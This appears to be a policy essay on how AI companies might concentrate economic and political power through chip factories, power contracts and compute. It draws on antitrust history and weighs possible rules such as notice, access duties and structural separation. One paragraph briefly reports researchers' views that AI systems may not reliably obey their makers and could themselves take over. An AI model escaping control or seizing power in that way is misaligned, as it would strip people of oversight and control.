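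Customers restrain some companies more than others. Losing the rent from Anthropic would badly hurt SpaceX. A company that sold to 100 million households would have much less to fear from losing any one of them, although they could still restrain it if they all had a rival to switch to. Several AI companies also need investors because they spend more than they earn. A company that earned enough to pay for its own expansion would no longer be restrained by them.

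Building its own chip factory would make an AI company more independent, but wouldn't by itself give it power over others. The company would have little power if ministries and hospitals could quickly switch to another developer. Its independence becomes dangerous when many others can't do without it, because it can then refuse to serve them without much harm to itself.

### Governments that need the company

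Government is usually the last restraint on a company, and Hadshar describes how it might lose the will to act. Most governments now benefit when their citizens are healthy and educated, because productive workers pay more tax. If automation removed most jobs and AI companies paid nearly all the tax, officials would gain less from serving citizens and more from pleasing the companies. Her other two economic routes to extreme concentration of power are outgrowing the rest of the world, as in Davidson's argument, and claiming the resources of space before anyone else can.

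Hadshar compares the first route to the resource curse, in which states that depend on oil or diamonds for revenue often treat their people badly. She puts oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway remains a healthy democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway also depends on oil much less than the other states do, and Hadshar expects that nearly all government revenue could eventually come from AI.

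These percentages also suggest how costly it might be to confront a company, though Hadshar doesn't make the calculation. If one company supplied 30% of a government's revenue and shut down for six months during a dispute, the government would lose 15% of a year's revenue. At 90% it would lose 45%, and many officials would rather settle. The number of companies matters as much as the size of the industry. If five rival companies paid those taxes, a dispute with one would cost the government far less, and the other four might take its customers.

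Her interviewer objected that pensioners and the unemployed keep their votes even though they pay little tax. Hadshar agreed that values matter, and doesn't expect rich democracies to abolish elections, but she fears that elections would decide less. Parties might use biased AI systems to choose their candidates, who would compete over the size of state handouts while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. She expects governments to share out some of the wealth. But people who live on handouts can't go on strike, so they would have less influence than people with wages, even if they were richer.

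Defense could create the same kind of dependence. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories, in partnership with technology companies. One of them, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to CSET (2025). A government that buys machines for its own laboratories stays fairly independent, because the supplier can't easily take them back. It takes a greater risk when it buys AI as a service, because the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. The United States doesn't seem to depend on any one developer yet. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it would be unlikely to do if it couldn't manage without the company.

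Governments may also resist, since officials, voters and the press all have power to lose. Anyone trying to seize power with AI would also have to trust the AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher that reliably does what its makers want. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is even partly right, a chief executive who replaced the staff with AI might end up with less control than before.

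### Factories can't run away

Owning factories and power plants arguably makes a company easier to control. A developer that rents compute in several countries can copy its models from one country to another within days, but a company that has spent $100 billion on a chip factory in Texas can't move it. Officials can tax the factory, shut off its gas pipeline or send the police.

Some historical evidence suggests that companies become more exposed to governments once they have built infrastructure. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that foreign mining and oil companies got good terms from governments before they invested and worse ones afterwards, which he called the obsolescing bargain. In the following decade, several governments took over oil fields that foreign companies had developed. AI infrastructure seems similarly exposed. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*,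 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI depends on centralised and vulnerable infrastructure, so power could become more fragile as it becomes more concentrated.

But a government must also have legal authority to act, or be willing to ignore the law. In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He took control easily, but within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and he gave the mills back. Courts that protect a company from an abusive president can also block a justified seizure, at least for long enough to matter in a fast-moving race.

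A government that seizes a company's infrastructure may not be able to run it, and automation could make this problem worse. Many engineers know how to run a gas plant, so a government could keep one going fairly easily. A chip factory would be much harder to run, and a data center is of limited use without the owner's models, which the company could delete or move. In the past, a government that took over a business could usually keep the staff. If AI systems had replaced the staff, there would be few people left to hire, and the company might control the AI systems from somewhere else.

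A government may also hesitate to interfere with a factory whose taxes it relies on, as a county with a single large campus might. According to the forum post, people who know their position is fragile also have a reason to consolidate it quickly. A company with $100 billion of exposed property has a strong reason to spend heavily on lobbying, though so does any large company that fears unfair treatment.

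A company might eventually escape outside control by moving into space. SpaceX hopes to run much of its computing hardware in orbit, where no county can tax it and no police force can enter. Hadshar is unsure whether the first company to reach space resources could keep them. For now, states can still control a company that owns satellites, because it needs government licences to launch them, and its launch sites, ground stations and managers are all on Earth.

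The immobility argument is therefore convincing for today's companies, which have few factories, rely on human staff and pay taxes that make up a small part of national revenue. It becomes weaker as those facts change. Even a successful seizure might not disperse power, because it would give whoever ran the government control of the chips, the power plants and perhaps the models.

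## Telling a bid for power from ordinary expansion

An AI company may buy chip factories and power plants to keep its customers supplied, or to prevent anyone else from supplying them. A government that can still restrain the company has to decide which purpose it has. This is difficult because both plans begin with the same purchases, and the company will probably give the same reason for them.

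### Intent, effect and later use

Whether an investment is a bid for power depends on three questions, which can have different answers: what the company wants, how the investment affects other people's options, and what the company could do with it later. A company that reserves ten years of gas turbines because its forecasters are too optimistic means no harm, but a rival that can't get a turbine is harmed as much as if the company had intended it. If a company builds a fab to hurt a rival, it may help the rival by easing a shortage.

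Power can also concentrate without anyone intending it. The 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration lists economic forces alongside deliberate power grabs, and warns that concentrated wealth would make a later power grab easier. Suppose five developers each try to reserve a two-year supply of memory chips, only because they fear a shortage. The two that can borrow most cheaply outbid the others, earn more from the extra chips, and outbid them by more in the next round. After several rounds, these two have nearly all the available chips.

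Intent matters most for punishing a company or predicting what it will do next. The effect on others matters regardless of intent, and an outsider can estimate it by asking how many chips or megawatts everyone else would have without the investment. How the asset is used later depends on who controls it, which contracts bind them and for how long. A well-meaning chief executive may retire, sell the company or change their mind while the fab is still in use.

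### Three companies with the same fab

Suppose three AI companies build identical chip factories in the same year. The first builds because it can't buy enough chips. The second wants to use up scarce machines and engineers so that its rivals go short. The third has no plan beyond growth. It has money to spend, and its managers earn bonuses for expanding. The chip shortage ends in the fifth year.

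| What an outsider sees | Company that wants to end its shortage | Company that wants to starve rivals | Company that just wants to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Announces the fab, blames the shortage and orders machines | The same | The same |
| Year 3 | Uses all its own chips and keeps buying from foundries | The same | The same |
| Year 6 | Sells spare output and cuts its foundry orders | Leaves production lines idle, keeps its foundry orders and turns away rivals who would pay | Sells some output and orders machines for a second fab |

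During the shortage, the hostile company can act like an ordinary business because it has no spare chips to withhold from customers. Its behaviour differs only in year six, when an ordinary business would be looking for buyers.

Even then an outsider could be mistaken. The company that wanted to end its shortage might have idle lines because one of its products failed, and the hostile one might sell a few chips to rivals to look harmless. The company that just wants to grow might also do more damage. Suppose the hostile company's idle lines could have made 5 units of chips for rivals, while the growing company's fab takes machines that the foundries would have used to make 20 units for them. Rivals then lose four times as many chips because of the growing company.

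All three companies own the same fab in year seven, so any of them could start refusing customers then. If an early lead in AI lasts, year six may be too late to tell a company seeking power from one that is expanding for ordinary reasons.

### What an observer can infer

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. Suppose 5% of the companies able to build a fab are seeking dominance. If 80% of those build one, and 60% of the other companies do too, then the chance that a company with a fab is seeking dominance is

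$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 6.6\%.$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 40 that seek dominance would build fabs, but so would 570 that don't. A fab is therefore very weak evidence that its owner seeks dominance, however large or expensive the fab is.

Now suppose that the observer sees a company leave spare capacity idle rather than sell it to rivals. If 50% of companies that seek dominance do this and only 5% of others do, then the chance is

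$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 34\%.$$

Leaving capacity idle is stronger evidence of a bid for power than building a fab. Companies that seek dominance are ten times as likely as other companies to leave capacity idle, but only 1.3 times as likely to build a fab. Even so, a company that leaves capacity idle is probably not seeking dominance. If it had sold its spare capacity to rivals instead, the chance that it was seeking dominance would have fallen from 5% to about 2.7%.

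These numbers are invented for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. If 20% of ordinary companies left capacity idle, the 34% would drop to 12%. Two careful people can also reach opposite conclusions from the same idle production line if their initial estimates differ. Someone who first thought the chance of a bid for power was 1% would raise it to 9%, while someone who started at 20% would end at 71%.

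Observers can also count the same evidence twice. A company that leaves capacity idle has usually refused to sell it, so the refusal adds little evidence. Someone who treated the refusal as a separate sign of equal strength would put the probability of a bid for power at 84%, when it should still be close to 34%.

Estimating the real percentages would require a list of companies known to have sought dominance, and nobody has one. The best substitute is a few antitrust cases in which investigators could read a company's internal documents and question its managers under oath.

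### Alcoa and the power companies

Making aluminum takes a great deal of electricity, so the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) needed large supplies of power, as AI companies do. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), patents gave Alcoa a lawful monopoly until 1909. By 1895 it was also buying hydroelectric power, and at least three of its contracts barred the power company from supplying any other aluminum maker.

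In 1912 Alcoa accepted a court decree that declared several of its restrictive agreements unlawful. It didn't tell the government about some of its power contracts. It later said it had forgotten them, and the trial judge believed this.

After 1912 Alcoa mostly just grew. It had two plants that year and made less than 42 million pounds of aluminum. By 1934 it had five plants and was making about 327 million pounds a year, and nobody else in the United States had made any new aluminum. The government sued in 1937. The trial produced more than 40,000 pages of testimony, including seven weeks from Alcoa's chairman, and the judge ruled for Alcoa on every point.

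In the Alcoa appeal, Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit first had to decide how much of the market Alcoa controlled. The trial judge had arrived at 33% by counting recycled metal as competition and leaving out the aluminum Alcoa used in its own products. Hand included that aluminum, because the products Alcoa made from it reduced demand for other companies' aluminum. He left out recycled metal, because Alcoa had controlled its supply through how much new metal it made in earlier years. This brought Alcoa's share to over 90%, which Hand considered a monopoly. He doubted that 60% or 64% would be enough, and was sure that 33% would not. By the same reasoning, chips from a fab that supplies only its owner would still count towards the owner's market share.

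Having a monopoly was not in itself illegal, because a company might get one by accident or through "superior skill, foresight and industry". But Hand found that Alcoa had deliberately kept its monopoly, since nothing had forced it to "keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". The government didn't have to prove any further plan to exclude rivals, and it didn't matter that Alcoa's profits were only about 10% a year.

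Intent did matter to another charge, that Alcoa had bought bauxite deposits and hydroelectric sites only to keep them from competitors. Hand said the purchases were innocent if Alcoa honestly expected to need them. Alcoa hadn't fully used some of the sites, but its production had grown so fast that this proved little. Hand also accepted the trial judge's view that Alcoa's executives were truthful. An AI company with unused power sites could offer the same defence, and its growth would make that defence quite convincing.

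The Second Circuit ruled against Alcoa but left the remedy until after the war. By then Alcoa had less than half of the industry, according to Whittemore in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. The government still asked for the company to be split in two, and a judge refused in 1950. Alcoa's new competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, had grown by taking over aluminum plants that the government built during the war, so public investment had done more than the lawsuit to end the monopoly.

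### DuPont's plan to take all the growth

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and paper. In 1972 DuPont had about 30% of the American market and a cheaper process than its rivals. It earned a 29% return on its investment and estimated that its rivals earned between 3% and 12%. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980), DuPont planned to supply nearly all the growth in demand by enlarging its plants and building a big new one. It expected to have 56% of the market by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985.

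DuPont's internal documents were highly incriminating. Its planners calculated the price at which rivals would start to expand, and wanted to charge less than that while still earning enough to pay for DuPont's own expansion. They noted that publicity about the new plant in De Lisle, Mississippi, had made competitors hesitate. They warned that cancelling the plant would give DuPont "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise".

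DuPont argued that its senior managers weren't responsible for brainstorming by planners below them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, disagreed because the senior managers had consistently followed the planners' main recommendations. It concluded that DuPont had tried to use its influence over prices to deprive rivals of the money to expand, but it still dismissed the case.

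DuPont didn't yet have a monopoly, so the charge was that it had tried to get one. Proving this required showing a specific intent to control prices or destroy competition, conduct that unfairly excluded rivals, and a dangerous probability of success. The FTC thought DuPont was close enough to a monopoly to meet the last requirement. But every company wants to beat its competitors, so the FTC refused to infer unlawful intent from that wish alone, and the case depended on whether DuPont's conduct was reasonable.

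The FTC's lawyers argued that the plan made sense only if it ended in a monopoly. They calculated that it would earn DuPont less than a cautious plan at first, but $387 million more by 1992. The commissioners replied that a company with low costs and growing demand would want a large, efficient plant even if it could never raise its prices. The De Lisle plant was no larger than efficiency and the demand forecasts justified. DuPont hadn't sold below cost, made false announcements, built excess capacity or tied up customers with restrictive contracts.

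The decision protects customers from a rule that would punish the lowest-cost producer for growing. It is less reassuring about concentration of power, because a company can come to dominate an industry through steps that are each reasonable, even if its managers hope to hold back competitors. The FTC said the government might still have grounds to act without abusive conduct if a lasting monopoly resulted and efficiency didn't justify it.

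### Weyerhaeuser and the price of logs

The third case concerned a company that paid a lot for a scarce input. By 2001 the timber company Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its part of the Pacific Northwest, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc*. It had invested more than $75 million in its sawmills there during the 1990s. Ross-Simmons, a competitor, accused Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of logs to drive other mills out of business.

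The trial judge told the jury that Weyerhaeuser could be liable if it had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep them from Ross-Simmons. Damages came to $79 million after the tripling that is usual in American antitrust cases (Arnold & Porter, 2007). Weyerhaeuser appealed to the Supreme Court with the government's support. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* framed the question as whether Ross-Simmons had to prove that Weyerhaeuser took a short-term loss and had a dangerous probability of later recovering it.

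In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously limited when high bids break antitrust law. The bids must raise the bidder's costs so much that it sells its own product at a loss, and the bidder must be likely to recover that loss later by paying less for the input. Suppose a sawmill bids so much for logs that it loses $10 million a year for two years, until its rival closes. Its bids would be illegal only if it was then likely to save more than $20 million on logs before new buyers arrived and pushed the price back up.

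The Court wanted to avoid discouraging honest competition. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company might have a "multitude" of legitimate reasons to bid high. Its customers may want more lumber, for example, or it may waste less of each log. Such cases would now be very difficult to win, according to Mondaq.

This test would work poorly for AI. Losing money doesn't distinguish a hostile developer from an ordinary one, because many developers accept losses while they grow. Hong reports, for example, that SpaceX lost $541 million in its first quarter as a public company. A hostile developer that wanted a year's lead over its rivals might also never try to recover its losses through cheaper chips.

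### Signs and their innocent explanations

These cases and a few others that the FTC reviewed suggest what to look for.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier promises not to serve the company's rivals | Alcoa's early power contracts | The supplier wanted a committed buyer before it invested |
| Capacity stands idle although rivals would pay for it | The FTC looked for this at DuPont and didn't find it | Demand fell, or the owner will need the capacity soon |
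| The company refuses a profitable sale | A newspaper that turned away advertisers | The customer may not pay, or the sale is a security risk |
| The company buys more than it seems to need | The accusation against Weyerhaeuser | It overestimated demand or feared a shortage |
| The company announces capacity that it may never build | The accusation against DuPont | Its plans were honest but circumstances changed |
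| The company hides how many chips it has | Most AI companies | The number would help competitors and suppliers |

Exclusive terms are probably the clearest sign of a bid for power. A company that only wants electricity can reserve the amount it needs, and gains nothing more by keeping electricity from its competitors. Alcoa's contracts barred power companies from selling to other aluminum makers but let them sell to towns and other industries. A supplier's need for a committed buyer can explain a large order, but not a ban on selling to one kind of customer.

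A refusal to sell is most suspicious when it applies only to competitors. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the only newspaper in its market refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a competing radio station. It was turning away revenue with no business reason, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was an attempt to monopolise. A fab owner that supplied banks and carmakers but no AI developers would raise the same suspicion, unless it could show that the developers wanted chips it couldn't make.

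The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that companies can deter newcomers by keeping spare capacity, because they could use it to flood the market and make a newcomer's investment unprofitable. But the antitrust scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner thought a monopolist would rarely pay for so much unused equipment, and that courts would struggle to tell this strategy from capacity left idle by an ordinary fall in demand. DuPont was prepared to let its De Lisle plant stand idle for a year. AI chips lose value quickly, so leaving them unused is expensive and seems more suspicious, though many are unused only because they don't have electricity yet.

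The date of a plan can help show whether it was aimed at a rival. The National Football League (NFL) offered teams to two new cities in 1960, just as a rival league was starting up. The offers looked like an attack on the new league, but a court found that the NFL had planned the expansion before its rival existed. Board papers from when a plan was made are therefore better evidence of its purpose than a statement written after someone complains.

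Secrecy about chip counts is weak evidence of a bid for power because it is common. If 90% of companies that seek dominance hide their counts and 85% of other companies do too, secrecy raises the probability that a company seeks dominance from 5% to only 5.3%. Giving a regulator false counts would be much stronger evidence.

A company that knows how investigators identify a bid for power can try to avoid every sign of one. To do so, it has to use or sell its spare capacity, accept its competitors' orders, and leave its suppliers free to serve others. A company that did all this for years would have given its rivals much of what they needed, whatever its intentions.

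### Terafab

Musk says Terafab is a response to a chip shortage. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said in March 2026, according to Rumage's (2026) *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*. He put the chip industry's output at 20 gigawatts a year, about 2% of what he thinks his companies will eventually use. SpaceX's warnings to investors fit this account. The Star reports that SpaceX said it had no long-term contracts with many of its chip suppliers. The company also said its plans for AI in orbit needed far more chips than it could currently get, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. These statements deserve more weight than a speech because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. However, a company trying to deprive its rivals of chips could truthfully say the same things.

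The other evidence so far mostly points to ordinary expansion. No public document shows that a supplier has promised to refuse Terafab's competitors. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which a company determined to hold back other developers would be less likely to do. Musk has also talked about subleasing factory space to TSMC. Terafab hasn't built any production lines yet, so it is too early to check whether it leaves them idle.

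Musk also plans to keep buying all the chips his current suppliers can offer, which could leave rivals short. But any company with a large enough shortage would do the same, so the plan is better evidence of Terafab's possible effect than of Musk's intentions.

The gap between Terafab's announced size and its commitments resembles what DuPont was accused of. If TSMC believed that a terawatt of chips was coming, it might build less, and supply would shrink even if Terafab never opened. This seems unlikely, because SpaceX has told investors that its partners can leave, and ASML has left most of the possible orders out of its forecasts. Electrek finds the timing suspicious because SpaceX announced Terafab only two months before it published its prospectus, which suggests that it wanted to impress investors. That may be a reason to doubt the plan, but it isn't evidence of a bid for power.

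Terafab's applications for tax relief offer a rough test of whether the project makes sense as an ordinary business. Hong reports that, according to the applications, the project's return would fall below the company's minimum without the relief, and the project would probably move to a state such as Arizona. A company that wanted control regardless of profit wouldn't need a minimum return. But applicants for tax relief have an incentive to say that they might leave, so this is weak evidence too.

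On the invented numbers above, an observer who began by thinking a bid for power was 5% likely would have little reason to go beyond 6.6%. Terafab's possible later use is more worrying. If the fab succeeds, Musk could decide in the 2030s to keep its chips from other developers, even if he has no such plan today. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it will be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and that it intends to use exemptions from some of the exchange's governance requirements.

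Outsiders can't know who will be entitled to the chips. In May, Electrek found no published terms on who would own the technology or share the revenue. By July, Tesla hadn't used the word "Terafab" in any SEC filing, while SpaceX's final prospectus used it 51 times, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Outsiders also can't know whether ASML will build extra machines for Terafab or take them from other customers' orders. Musk's private intentions are unknown too, and he may not have decided what he would do with a surplus that is years away.

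### Amazon and the Susquehanna reactors

Amazon's agreement to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant until 2042 seems to have an ordinary purpose, because Amazon needs reliable electricity for its data centers. Amazon and Talen, the plant's main owner, have not announced any promise to refuse sales to other AI companies, and about a quarter of the plant's output remains for other buyers. Amazon also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, whose AI models compete with Amazon's own.

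The agreement is still worse for others than a contract for a new plant, because it mainly redirects existing power in a region already short of it. But the amount is small compared with the shares in the court cases. It equals about 1.3% of the capacity that the grid operator, PJM, secured for 2027, while Weyerhaeuser bought 65% of the alder logs and Alcoa supplied over 90% of the new aluminum available in the United States, including imports.

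Amazon will also have less scope to misuse the electricity once the supply moves onto the public grid, because other customers can then use whatever Amazon doesn't take. It could still delay other data centers nearby by holding on to grid connections that it isn't using. An outsider who saw an empty site with a large connection would find it hard to tell whether Amazon was blocking competitors or leaving itself room to grow. The judges in the Alcoa case had the same difficulty with unused hydroelectric sites.

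Large power contracts are often partly confidential, so an exclusive term could exist without the public knowing. No one can observe what would have happened without the agreement, either. Amazon's purchase may have taken power from a competitor, if Talen would otherwise have sold it to another AI company, or mostly from households and other businesses, if Talen would have kept supplying the grid.

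## Rules that could limit concentration, and what they miss

Proving what a company intends is slow and uncertain. The government needed eight years to win its case against Alcoa, and the cases against DuPont and Weyerhaeuser failed. Some rules don't require this proof. The most important in the United States is merger review, which lets officials examine large purchases before they take effect. But an AI company can avoid this review by building a chip factory, or by contracting for a factory's output, instead of buying a company that owns one.

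### Buying, building and contracting

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report most deals worth more than $133.9 million to the FTC and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days before closing. If the agencies think a deal may substantially reduce competition, they can ask a court to block it. A company that builds its own factory isn't buying a business, so it has nothing to report. SpaceX needs permits for Terafab, but no official has to consider beforehand whether the plant would leave other AI developers short of chips.

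| What an AI company does | Does it have to notify the agencies first? |
|---|---|
| Buys a chipmaker or power developer | Usually |
| Builds a fab or power plant for itself | No |
| Buys new chips or lithography machines | No |
| Signs a long contract for electricity | No |
| Buys a new plant that the seller built in order to sell it | No |
| Buys a new plant that the seller built for its own use | Usually |
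| Buys up to 10% of a supplier's voting shares purely as an investment | No |
| Buys a similar stake to influence the supplier | Usually |

The exemptions are in *16 C.F.R. Part 802*, a set of federal regulations that includes worked examples. In one, a power company doesn't have to report a long-term contract to buy coal, however large, because coal is a supply it will use up. Electricity counts as a supply too, so Microsoft's 20-year contract for the output of Three Mile Island probably didn't have to be reported. In another example, a carmaker builds a plant, never opens it and sells it to a competitor. The companies must report the sale, but the carmaker never had to report building the plant.

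The FTC adopted many of these exemptions to spare businesses paperwork on deals that were unlikely to break antitrust law, according to the Federal Register (1996). The exemptions are sensible for ordinary supplies, but riskier when one buyer's contract takes a large part of a scarce input. The agencies can still sue over an exempt contract, but they may not learn of it until the supplier has committed its output.

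Small stakes can also escape review. A company that buys up to 10% of another as an investment and later decides to influence it does not have to report anything until it wants more shares, according to Mondaq's *What Counsel Should Know About Hart-Scott-Rodino Before Consummation of a Merger*. Buying non-voting shares requires no notice. The agencies do review some small stakes, such as Nvidia's purchase of about 4% of Intel, which the FTC cleared in December 2025.

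American law favors building over buying, with good reason. In 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped two Philadelphia banks from merging. The banks said they had to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs. The Court replied that they could open new branches there, and called growth by internal expansion "socially preferable to growth by acquisition". A merger removes a competitor and adds no capacity. A new branch gives customers another choice, and other banks can still open their own. But if an AI developer builds a chip factory with machines that TSMC would otherwise have received, the developer's rivals may get fewer chips.

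Requiring approval for every new fab would delay construction during a shortage. A narrower rule could require notice only when a frontier developer builds or reserves more than, say, a tenth of the supply of a bottleneck input. Terafab's possible order of 25 lithography machines a year would require notice because it equals about half of ASML's 2025 sales. Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant covers only 1.3% of the regional grid's capacity, so it would be exempt.

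### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The best public evidence on contracts and minority stakes comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used the agency's legal power to obtain contracts and internal documents from the companies until September 2024.

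The three cloud companies had reportedly invested about $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed in return to spend a large part of the money on their investors' clouds. One cloud company wrote that it risked little because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The investors had only limited formal control. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to tell the cloud company about important decisions in advance. Other terms restricted the developers more directly. One developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, so it couldn't attract customers to its own service by offering better models there first.

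The study also found signs that large partnerships left less compute for others. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. Changing suppliers was also slow. Public code suggests that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it agreed to do so.

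The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported only part of the report and emphasised what AI could do for economic growth. He replaced Khan as chair three days later. Some of the partnerships' terms have since changed without an order from any regulator. For example, Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

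The European Union went further on December 8, 2026, when it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Neither service met the act's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but they are the two largest clouds in the EU, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported after a preliminary decision in June. The companies have six months to comply. They must let customers switch between the software services on their clouds and move their data more easily, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026).

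These duties help a customer that wants to leave and has another supplier to move to. If Anthropic lost a large supplier during the shortage, it would have trouble finding spare chips, and the right to move its data wouldn't make more chips available. The Commission is still investigating whether the act is suited to cloud computing.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the authority recommended that it consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Akimitsu points out that the authority's main review of AI, in 2023, was about models and treated compute only as an obstacle for new developers. The authorities in all three jurisdictions could do little about the most concentrated stages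 of chip supply anyway, because most of those stages are located elsewhere.

### Making owners share

An access rule requires the owner of a bottleneck to serve competitors on the same terms as its own business. The clearest precedents come from electricity. Otter Tail Power supplied 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When several of them decided to run their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power to them over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal monopolisation.

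A general rule came 23 years later, in 1996, when FERC ordered the utilities it regulated to open their power lines to other producers on the same terms they applied to themselves. Independent power plants could then sell to distant customers. But the utilities still ran the lines and could favour their own plants in ways that were hard to detect. In 1999 FERC encouraged them to let independent operators run the lines, as PJM does today.

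A rule requiring equal terms would be harder to enforce for chips. Suppose a fab owner makes chips for $20 each and charges everyone $60, including its own AI division. The division's payments stay within the company, so the company's cost is $20 while its rivals pay $60. To give rivals a fair chance, a regulator would have to set the price itself.

During a shortage, the regulator would also have to divide up the chips. If the fab makes 100 chips, and its owner orders 100 and the owner's rivals together order 100, dividing the chips in proportion to orders gives each side 50. But if the rivals inflate their order to 300, they get 75.

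A duty to share can also discourage construction. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $50 billion to an owner that can keep all the chips, but only $35 billion to one that must sell half of them at a regulated price. The duty to share cuts the expected value from $25 billion to $17.5 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost, so the company doesn't build the fab and its rivals get no chips from it.

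The Supreme Court raised the same concern about investment in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of one of Verizon's competitors accused Verizon of filling competitors' orders late so that their customers would leave. The Court ruled that even a monopolist generally has no duty under antitrust law to help its competitors, and that judges are ill suited to act as "central planners" who set prices and quantities. It said the Otter Tail case was different partly because that utility had refused some customers a service it already sold to others.

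By this reasoning, a court might be more willing to stop SpaceX from singling out Anthropic while renting compute to others than to make Terafab sell chips it had always kept for its owners. A fab owner that wants to avoid any duty to share therefore has a reason never to sell to outsiders. Congress could still require access by statute, as it did for local telephone networks in 1996.

### Separating the stages

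An owner that must share still has a reason to favour itself. Separation removes that reason by forbidding a company to own both stages. The best-known American example is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the country's privately owned electricity industry, often through many layers of subsidiaries. An investor with just over half of a company that owned just over half of another, and so on through five layers, could control the utility at the bottom with only about

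$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

of its value.

The act limited most holding companies to one connected power system and closely related businesses, and banned most of the layers of holding companies. The industry fought it in the Supreme Court until 1946. By the late 1950s the number of registered holding companies had fallen from 216 to 18. Congress repealed the act in 2005, after critics argued that it kept investment out of the industry and that other regulators could protect customers.

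If the act were still in force, Google would find it very hard to buy an ordinary utility, because it might have to give up most of its other businesses. The act probably wouldn't have stopped Google from buying the power developer Intersect, because Congress exempted independent wholesale producers in 1992.

A similar law for AI could bar frontier developers from owning fabs, or cloud companies from developing frontier models. It would be easier to enforce than an access rule, because a regulator can check who owns a factory more easily than whether the owner treats everyone fairly. But customers could pay two markups instead of one.

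A ban on developer-owned fabs could also shrink the supply of chips. The ban would hurt rivals if the fab would have added to world output, but help them if it would have taken capacity from the foundries. Legislators would have to decide without knowing which to expect. Court fights could also delay a separation, as they did under the 1935 act, and one that took ten years could come far too late for AI.

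### Counting chips that nobody sells

A regulator can't apply most of these remedies without knowing how much compute each company has. Akimitsu cites Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and block access to it, and because very few companies produce it.

Compute is easiest to count when an AI company buys its chips from an outside supplier, because the supplier's revenue can be checked against the buyer's spending. Chips that cross a border also appear in customs records. If a company spends $30 billion on chips that cost $25,000 to $35,000 each, it gets about 860,000 to 1.2 million of them.

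A company that makes chips for its own use has no chip sales to report. Its accounts show what it spent on the factory, but not how many chips the factory made. An outsider might learn from suppliers how many wafers the factory uses and still not know the yield, the fraction of chips that work. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, it makes about 1.4 million working chips a year at a 20% yield and about 5 million at a 70% yield.

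In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a permanent rule was in place. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to disclose how many chips they own. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of the act's first year, argues that California's choices in applying it will affect AI policy around the world.

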